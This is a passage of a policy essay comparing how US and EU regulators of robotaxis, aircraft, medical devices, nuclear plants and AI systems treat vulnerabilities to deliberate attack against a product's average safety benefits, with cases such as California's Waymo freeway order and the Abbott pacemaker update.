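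American law had already judged defects by more than the number of people they had hurt. In a 1977 case about carburettors that caused engine fires, a federal appeals court held that a defect poses an unreasonable risk if the hazard is dangerous enough and at least some cases can definitely be expected in future. The manufacturer could not defend itself by showing that there had been few injuries in a large fleet. That reasoning is harder to apply to a software flaw that nobody has exploited, because engineers can predict that some worn carburettors will leak, but nobody can be certain that any criminal will use a particular vulnerability.

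NHTSA suggested a way around this difficulty in draft guidance in April 2016. To decide whether a vulnerability was a safety defect, the agency would consider how long ago the flaw was discovered, how much expertise an attack required, how widely people knew how the system worked, how large the window of opportunity was, and what equipment was needed. Four of these factors also appear in ISO/SAE 21434's method for rating attacks. The agency would judge how feasible an attack was without forecasting how often one would happen or comparing the car's average safety with anything.

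### Where American law accepts an average

One provision of US vehicle law does let regulators judge a vehicle by its average safety. NHTSA can exempt a manufacturer from a safety standard if compliance would prevent it from selling a vehicle whose "overall safety level" is at least equal to that of vehicles without an exemption. A robotaxi with no steering wheel could in principle qualify even if it were less safe in one respect, provided it was safer in others and the exemption served the public interest. NHTSA would compare it with ordinary vehicles that meet the standards, not directly with human drivers.

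The law has traditionally capped each exemption at 2,500 vehicles a year. The cap also limits the damage from an attack, though Congress did not write it with hackers in mind. If one attack compromised 2,500 cars and killed one person for every 20 cars, it would kill 125 people. With 100,000 cars, the same attack would kill 5,000. Cars in the two fleets would be equally safe on average, so raising the cap because of a good crash record would also raise the number of people a single attack could kill.

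### A ban based on who supplies the technology

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued a rule banning the import and sale of certain connected vehicles and components with links to China or Russia. The ban applies to software for outside communication and automated driving from model year 2027, and to communication hardware from model year 2030. The department was concerned that a hostile government could use its power over a supplier to collect data or interfere with vehicles in the United States.

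This rule would ban a Chinese robotaxi even if it were ten times safer than human drivers. That makes sense if the fear is that a government could hold access to the vehicles for years before using it, since the crash record would look excellent until then. The ban addresses the risk of correlated failure by excluding a supplier that might have both the motive and the means to cause it.

But the department's test does not count the people who would die in ordinary crashes if the ban kept out cheaper cars that would have replaced human drivers. RAND's argument about deaths caused by delay applies to this ban as much as to any other restriction. The ban also does nothing about an American operator that protects its update server badly, or a foreign intelligence agency that breaks in instead of relying on a supplier.

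### Federal plans in 2026

NHTSA has not yet settled on a federal test for automated driving. In January 2026, its *Notice and Request for Comment* sought views and supporting data on the draft global UN rules. It asked whether the rules were technically sound, whether they conflicted with US standards and how they might affect innovation. None of these questions concerned attackers. Countries that belong to the relevant treaty are expected to begin considering the rules for their own law, but can decline to adopt them if they explain why.

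NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance. It opened a public consultation on 31 July 2026, due to run for a year. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the possible chapters include safety cases, remote assistance, monitoring after launch and driving in work zones. No chapter title mentions cybersecurity. NHTSA has issued separate advice on cybersecurity since 2016, but keeping it apart from the safety guidance could repeat the division between safety teams and security teams.

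Even a detailed chapter on safety cases would only be advice, so no rule would stop an operator from publishing a strong comparison with human drivers while declining to explain how it would contain an attack. NHTSA (2026) has asked to continue its compulsory crash reporting for another three years, with simpler requirements focused on safety-critical information. This would preserve evidence about accidents, but it would reveal an attack only if the attack led to a reportable crash and someone recognised the cause.

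### California's freeway order

On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* quotes the department as finding "an imminent hazard to public safety" because Waymo's cars kept entering active construction zones. Three cars had just driven into a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame. In another incident, a Waymo appeared to try to get past a traffic break, in which a police car holds back the vehicles behind it.

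The DMV's order did not involve an attacker, but it shows that a good average safety record does not always protect a company from action over a specific hazard. Waymo had by then published its finding that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The DMV cited the repeated incursions and the failure of earlier remedies. It had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents on 18 May, and Waymo had then recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June.

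*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order applied to Waymo's permits for both commercial service and driverless testing, but only on freeways. The cars could still carry passengers on other roads, which supply most of the evidence for their safety. The restriction will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem.

Waymo then went further than the DMV required and stopped freeway driving in all five areas where its cars had been using freeways: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Because the cars share software, a hazard found in California gave the company reason to worry about its cars in Florida.

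A defender of the aggregate net-safety argument could object that the order may cause deaths. Some passengers will travel with human drivers instead, and some robotaxis will take longer routes on ordinary streets, which have more junctions and pedestrians. The DMV's published reasons contain no estimate of these effects. If the effects were large, a regulator who cared only about total deaths might have left the cars on the freeway while Waymo worked on a fix.

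That objection is weaker than it looks, because Waymo's good average comes from a comparison with human drivers that excludes freeways. A freeway record would also need to cover a very large number of miles to be useful evidence about deaths. By the rule of three, 10 million freeway miles without a death would still be compatible with 30 deaths per 100 million miles, more than 25 times the national rate that RAND used. Cars that repeatedly drive towards road workers are much better evidence about the danger than the absence of a death so far.

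The people at risk were road workers, one of the groups to which Koopman and Widen had said a safer fleet might transfer risk. Even if Waymo reduced total freeway deaths, construction crews could fairly object to facing a new danger for the benefit of passengers.

New California regulations, described by Sierra Daily News, also let local emergency officials limit a specific hazard by temporarily closing an area to automated vehicles. Cars already inside must leave, and no others may enter. A closure could have reduced congestion during the San Francisco power cut. It would be less reliable if attackers took over the cars, because officials send the instruction to the company, which must relay it to cars it may no longer control.

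The DMV could act on the construction-zone failures because they had happened several times in public. An attacker could reproduce such a failure by moving the cones and signs that mark a closure, and could wait until the cars were carrying passengers towards a crew at work. If a similar flaw had never caused a failure in ordinary driving, the department would have had no incidents to cite. It would have needed a researcher's demonstration, as with the Jeep, or a requirement that the company look for the flaw and report it.

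## How aviation, medical, nuclear and AI regulators have treated deliberate attack

California's motor vehicle department acted against Waymo after the company's cars repeatedly drove into construction zones. Regulators of aircraft, medical devices and nuclear plants have more experience with vulnerabilities that nobody has yet exploited. None of them automatically excuses a known vulnerability just because the expected harm is low, but they differ in how much weight they give to a product's benefits.

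| Sector | Test for ordinary failures | Test for attacks | Can benefits excuse a known weakness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | The worst failures must be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. | The manufacturer must protect the aircraft against electronic interference that endangers it. | No |
| Medical devices | Probable benefit must outweigh probable injury. | How easily could someone exploit the flaw, and how badly could it hurt patients? | Sometimes |
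| Nuclear power | The plant must meet design rules, which estimates of accident frequency support. | The plant must withstand an officially described attacker. | No |
| AI in the European Union | Accuracy and robustness must be "appropriate". | Resistance to attack must suit the risks. | Not automatically. The company judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. |

### Aviation's two rules

Section 25.1309 of the US airworthiness rules covers system failures on large aeroplanes. In its guidance, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) says that a failure that would probably destroy the aircraft should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. No single fault may cause such a failure. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) standardised these criteria across systems such as flight controls and engines. European rules use the same figure.

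If 5,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year, a failure at that limit would occur about once in 67 years. That rate does not apply when an attacker can cause the same failure by sending a command. The guidance accordingly excludes sabotage from the outside events, such as lightning and bird strikes, that engineers must include in the analysis.

Europe has a separate rule for deliberate interference, section 25.1319, which has applied to new designs of large aeroplanes since January 2021. The FAA proposed a matching US rule in August 2024, six days before it published the new version of 25.1309. The FAA's *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024) would require protection against "intentional unauthorized electronic interactions" that could make an aircraft, engine or propeller less safe. According to a summary by the law firm Jones Day, *New FAA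 Regulations Target Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities in Aircraft Design* (2024), manufacturers would have to identify and assess these risks and plan how to control them. The proposal has no equivalent of the one-in-a-billion target.

On 1 June, Chemical Facility Security News (2026) reported that the FAA had not yet sent a final version of the US rule to the White House for approval. Until it finishes the rule, the FAA sets "special conditions" for individual aircraft designs whose connections create new risks. Manufacturers therefore already have to address attacks, but the requirements can vary. The conditions announced on 1 June were less extensive than the proposed rule.

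The FAA can also order changes to aircraft already in service. In February 2026 it required owners of certain Bombardier aeroplanes to fit locking features to network interfaces, according to National Law Review's *The Federal Aviation Administration Adopts New Airworthiness Directive for Bombardier Inc. Airplanes* (2026). The agency adopted the order before inviting comments. Canada's aviation authority had classed the problem as an unsafe condition a year earlier.

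As far as anyone has reported, no successful attack prompted the order. *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), by GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, found no reports of a successful cyberattack on avionics, the electronics that control and monitor an aircraft. It did not treat that record as proof of safety, because more connections give attackers more opportunities. Airlines had to fit the locks even though flying is much safer than driving.

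An aircraft also depends on systems that its manufacturer does not control. GAO found that the FAA's certification process followed all the key practices for protecting avionics, but that the FAA had fully met only three of seven objectives for protecting its own networks and systems. Similarly, a robotaxi's maker can secure the car without securing the mobile network it uses.

### Why the FDA asks how easily someone could exploit a flaw

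The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) comes closest to accepting the argument that a system is safe enough if it reduces harm overall. When it decides whether a medical device is safe and effective, it must by law weigh the probable benefit to health against the probable risk of injury. A pacemaker that occasionally fails can pass this test, because many of its users would be worse off without one.

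When assessing the risk of attacks, the FDA asks companies to consider exploitability instead of probability. Its current guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), explains that companies cannot work out the likelihood of a security incident from historical data or modelling. For example, an infusion pump may have a factory password that nobody has yet misused, but that record would be little evidence of safety once someone published the password.

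The company considers how easily an attacker could use the password and how that would affect patients. Under the guidance, the company should also describe separately how an attack could harm many patients at once. This description addresses correlated failure more directly than the severity grades used for cars.

The guidance is not binding, but section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act is. Since March 2023 it has applied to new applications for devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The manufacturer must

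- plan how it will find and deal with vulnerabilities after sale;
- have processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure, and provide updates;
- list the software components in the device, including those from other suppliers.

If a critical vulnerability could cause uncontrolled risks, the manufacturer must fix it as soon as possible, without waiting for its next regular update. A good clinical record does not remove this duty. But "reasonable assurance" is not a guarantee, and the FDA keeps some discretion over how to handle a flaw in a device that patients already depend on.

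### The Abbott pacemakers

The FDA had to use that discretion in August 2017, when it announced a security update for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States made by St Jude Medical, which Abbott had since acquired. Someone nearby with commercially available equipment could have sent radio commands to a pacemaker to drain its battery or change the patient's heartbeat. The FDA knew of no patients harmed by such an attack.

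The update made the pacemaker check that any device trying to communicate with it had permission. Patients had to visit a clinic for the update, which took about three minutes. The pacemaker kept working in a backup mode during that time, but the update could go wrong. The FDA published failure rates from the manufacturer's earlier updates. The last column shows how many failures those rates would mean if all 465,000 patients had the update.

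| Problem during the update | Rate | Expected number of patients |
|---|---|---|
| The update fails and the pacemaker returns to its old software | 0.161% | about 750 |
| The pacemaker loses its settings | 0.023% | about 107 |
| The pacemaker stops working completely | 0.003% | about 14 |

If a complete failure were as harmful as an attack, the update would benefit any patient whose chance of suffering an attack over the pacemaker's remaining life was more than 3 in 100,000. The real threshold should be lower, because clinic staff can respond to a failure immediately. For patients who depended heavily on their pacemakers, the FDA advised doctors to consider doing the update at a site with temporary pacing equipment.

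The FDA published no estimate of the chance of an attack. It told doctors and patients to discuss the update's risks and benefits at the next regular appointment and decide whether it was appropriate. It also recommended against removing the pacemakers as a precaution. If 1% of replacement operations had caused a serious complication, replacing all 465,000 devices would have seriously harmed 4,650 people.

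The FDA had been much stricter two years earlier. In July 2015 it strongly encouraged hospitals to stop using Hospira's Symbiq infusion pump, because an intruder on a hospital's network could control the pump and change a patient's dose. Again, the FDA knew of no attack on a patient. But hospitals could replace the pumps without surgery. One intruder might also have reached many pumps through the network, whereas an attacker had to get close to each pacemaker.

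### The attacker that a nuclear plant must withstand

Since 1977, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US nuclear plants, has required them to plan for an attack it defines, called the design-basis threat. The NRC specifies the number of attackers and their training, weapons and tactics instead of estimating how often terrorists will attack.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes an outline of the attacks that nuclear power plants must be able to defend against, but keeps the details secret. The outline includes teams of trained attackers, help from an insider, vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. Mock attackers test each plant's guards at least once every three years. A plant that fails cannot make up for it with a good accident record or an estimate of how many deaths from coal pollution it has prevented.

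The NRC's design-basis threat leaves out attackers that the NRC considers the government's responsibility. Plant owners do not have to defend against a foreign state, and when the NRC updated the rule in 2007, it did not require them to defend against attacks from the air. The campaign groups Public Citizen and San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, along with New York State, challenged the 2007 rule, but the Ninth Circuit upheld it in *Public Citizen v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2009). A design-basis threat therefore gives no assurance about the attackers it leaves out.

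The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long maintained that nobody can usefully quantify the likelihood of terrorism. In a 1996 study, it wrote that it could not accurately quantify the threat of sabotage, yet it called the risk small because security rules made a successful attack unlikely and the resulting release of radiation should be no worse than in a severe accident. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, it said that even a qualitative assessment of the likelihood of an attack on a particular facility would be highly speculative.

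### Two courts, two answers

Courts had to decide whether the NRC could leave terrorism out of its environmental reviews. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions but does not tell them what to decide, so the cases were about whether the NRC had to study the consequences of an attack. The NRC had to require protection against the design-basis threat regardless of how the courts ruled.

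In the first case, the owner of Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the Californian coast, wanted to store up to 140 casks of spent fuel there. Mothers for Peace and the Sierra Club asked the NRC to consider an attack on the storage site. The NRC refused on four grounds: an attack was too remote from its licensing decision, the risk could not be determined, the law did not require a worst-case analysis, and a public review was the wrong place to discuss security secrets.

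In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006), the Ninth Circuit rejected all four of the NRC's reasons for leaving terrorist attacks out of its environmental review. It held that an agency can study likely weapons, weak points and releases of radiation without a numerical probability of attack, as the NRC already did when it planned plant security. The judges also found it hard to reconcile the NRC's claim that attacks were "remote and highly speculative" with the "top to bottom" security review it had begun in response to the threat.

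Three years later, the Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, reached the opposite result in *New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2009). The owner of the Oyster Creek plant had applied to run it for another 20 years, and New Jersey wanted the NRC to study an aircraft attack. The court gave two independent reasons for refusing to require the study.

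First, the link between renewing the licence and the effects of an attack was too weak, because a terrorist would have to commit a crime and the agencies responsible for preventing it would have to fail. The NRC controlled the plant's equipment but not the airspace above it. The judges compared the case with an earlier ruling that fertiliser manufacturers were not legally responsible for the 1993 World Trade Center bombing.

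Second, the NRC had already studied severe accidents and concluded that the effects of an attack would be no worse. New Jersey had not shown that an attack would have different effects, or that the NRC could carry out a more meaningful analysis. The court accepted that calling a risk unquantifiable does not excuse an agency from studying it, but it put the burden on New Jersey to suggest a better analysis.

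The two cases differed in that Diablo Canyon involved a new storage site and Oyster Creek an existing plant. But the Third Circuit openly disagreed with the earlier ruling about how closely a government decision must be linked to an attack.

Neither of the Third Circuit's reasons fits a robotaxi fleet well. An operator controls its own update server, so a regulator can require changes there without taking over another agency's job. An accident and an attack could both melt a reactor core, but an attack on a fleet could involve thousands of cars at once, so a study of ordinary crashes can't show how bad it would be.

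### What a study without probabilities looks like

The NRC's second attempt to assess attacks at Diablo Canyon shows how a regulator can do so without estimating their frequency. The Ninth Circuit's *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2011) describes how NRC staff used information from law enforcement and intelligence agencies to choose plausible attacks, including a ground assault and the impact of a large aircraft. The staff then calculated the radiation dose for the nearest resident. They expected it to be well below 5 rem, the yearly limit for American nuclear workers, even in the most severe of these attacks.

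The staff concluded that the probability of an attack was acceptable, although they could not readily quantify it. They also rated how difficult an attack would be, using an "Ease" indicator based on the time, complexity and technology required. This indicator is similar to the attack feasibility ratings in car standards.

Mothers for Peace objected that the NRC had left out the worst case, in which attackers set fire to a fuel canister and contaminate a wide area. The NRC said its staff knew about such fires and that they did not change the result, but it refused to discuss the details even in a closed hearing. The court accepted this. The NRC's low dose estimate depended on which attacks it had chosen to analyze, and outsiders could not check whether it had chosen the right ones.

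Later decisions have limited the effect of the 2006 ruling without overturning it. In *SDNBCC v. USDOD* (2016), the Ninth Circuit again held that an agency had to consider terrorism, this time at a Navy site in San Diego, but found the Navy's short analysis sufficient. In 2025 the US Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies on the scope of environmental reviews, which makes another ruling like the 2006 one less likely.

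### Fewer guards if the worst attack does little harm

In June 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed changing how much security a nuclear plant needs. *Modernizing Security Requirements* (NRC, 2026) would keep the design-basis threat, which describes the attackers a plant must defend against, but allow an owner to look for "achievable target sets". These are groups of equipment and other protections that those attackers could defeat, making a dangerous release of radiation unavoidable. The limit is a dose of 25 rem at set distances from the reactor.

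If the owner could show that the plant had no achievable target set, even without action by guards or operators, the plant would be exempt from most physical security requirements but not from separate rules on cybersecurity and staff vetting. If that result depended on guards or operators, the owner would have to show that they would act when needed. A plant with an achievable target set would need the full security programme.

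This exemption depends on how much harm an attack could do, not on how often attacks happen. A similar rule for robotaxis might allow fewer guards at an assistance centre if tests showed that the centre's commands could only make the cars pull over safely.

Other parts of the proposal are harder to defend on those grounds. The NRC would drop the requirement for at least ten armed responders at each plant and let some owners rely on the police. Owners who relied on outside forces alone would need its prior approval. The NRC estimates that the whole proposal, which also covers matters such as drug testing, would save $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, nearly all of it for industry. The Union of Concerned Scientists warns in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that owners could "dramatically weaken" their defences and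 make a meltdown more likely.

The NRC has also proposed replacing "high assurance" of protection with "reasonable assurance". It says the two mean the same in practice, and that security rules should not aim for zero risk. The proposal was probably not final in late October, because *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) then described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the same presidential order.

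### The European Union's AI rules

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. These are separate requirements, so an accurate system can still fail because it is easy to attack. The Act names several attacks that developers must address where appropriate:

- poisoning, in which someone corrupts the training data or a ready-made component of the model;
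- adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make the model fail;
- attacks that extract confidential information.

The EU AI Act goes further in addressing deliberate attack than most car standards, which often don't cover attacks on the learned model. But it doesn't say how capable an attacker the system must resist, and it requires only measures that suit the circumstances and the risks. Article 9 also requires the developer to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer could mention the system's benefits to explain that judgement, but could not use them in place of security work.

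An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. Cars have their own approval rules, so Article 15 does not apply to them directly, but the European Commission must take the article's requirements into account when it writes new rules for AI in vehicles.

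A different part of the Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Developers of the most capable ones must test them against attackers and protect them from theft. Since July 2025, developers have been able to show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Its safety and security chapter covers four main risks: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

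A developer that signs the chapter sets levels of risk in advance and goes ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable after allowing a safety margin. Its safeguards must withstand deliberate attacks, including jailbreaks. The developer also states which attackers it intends to stop from stealing the model, including its own staff and outsiders who do not work for a state. This statement resembles a design-basis threat, except that the developer writes it.

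The chapter lets a developer do without independent outside evaluators if it can show that a new model is at least as safe as one that has already passed a full assessment. The comparison is with another model and for a specific risk, so a chatbot's success in helping millions of patients would not count towards showing that it refuses to help someone make a poison.

### When benefits can justify leaving a weakness in place

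The FDA weighed the pacemakers' benefits against the risk of attack because the available remedies could also hurt the patients. Each patient could also take part in the decision, and an attacker had to get close to each patient. Hospitals could replace the Symbiq pumps at much less risk to patients, so the pumps' benefits were a poor reason to keep using them.

Withdrawing a robotaxi fleet would send passengers back to human drivers, who kill more people, just as removing a pacemaker endangers the patient. But one intruder might gain access to the whole fleet, and pedestrians have not agreed to the risk.

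Suppose engineers find a flaw that would let an intruder take over the invented fleet, and repairs would take a month. The fleet saves 100 lives a year in ordinary driving, or about eight a month. If an attack would kill 5,000 people, suspending the fleet saves lives on average only if the chance of an attack that month is more than about 1 in 600. If the operator can first isolate the fleet's 20 networks from one another, so that an attack would kill 250, the threshold rises to 1 in 30.

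A regulator would still have to judge whether the real chance was above or below that threshold. This would be easier if only the company's engineers knew about the flaw than if someone had published instructions for exploiting it. If instructions had been published, the regulator would have good reason to suspend at least the networks that the operator could not isolate.
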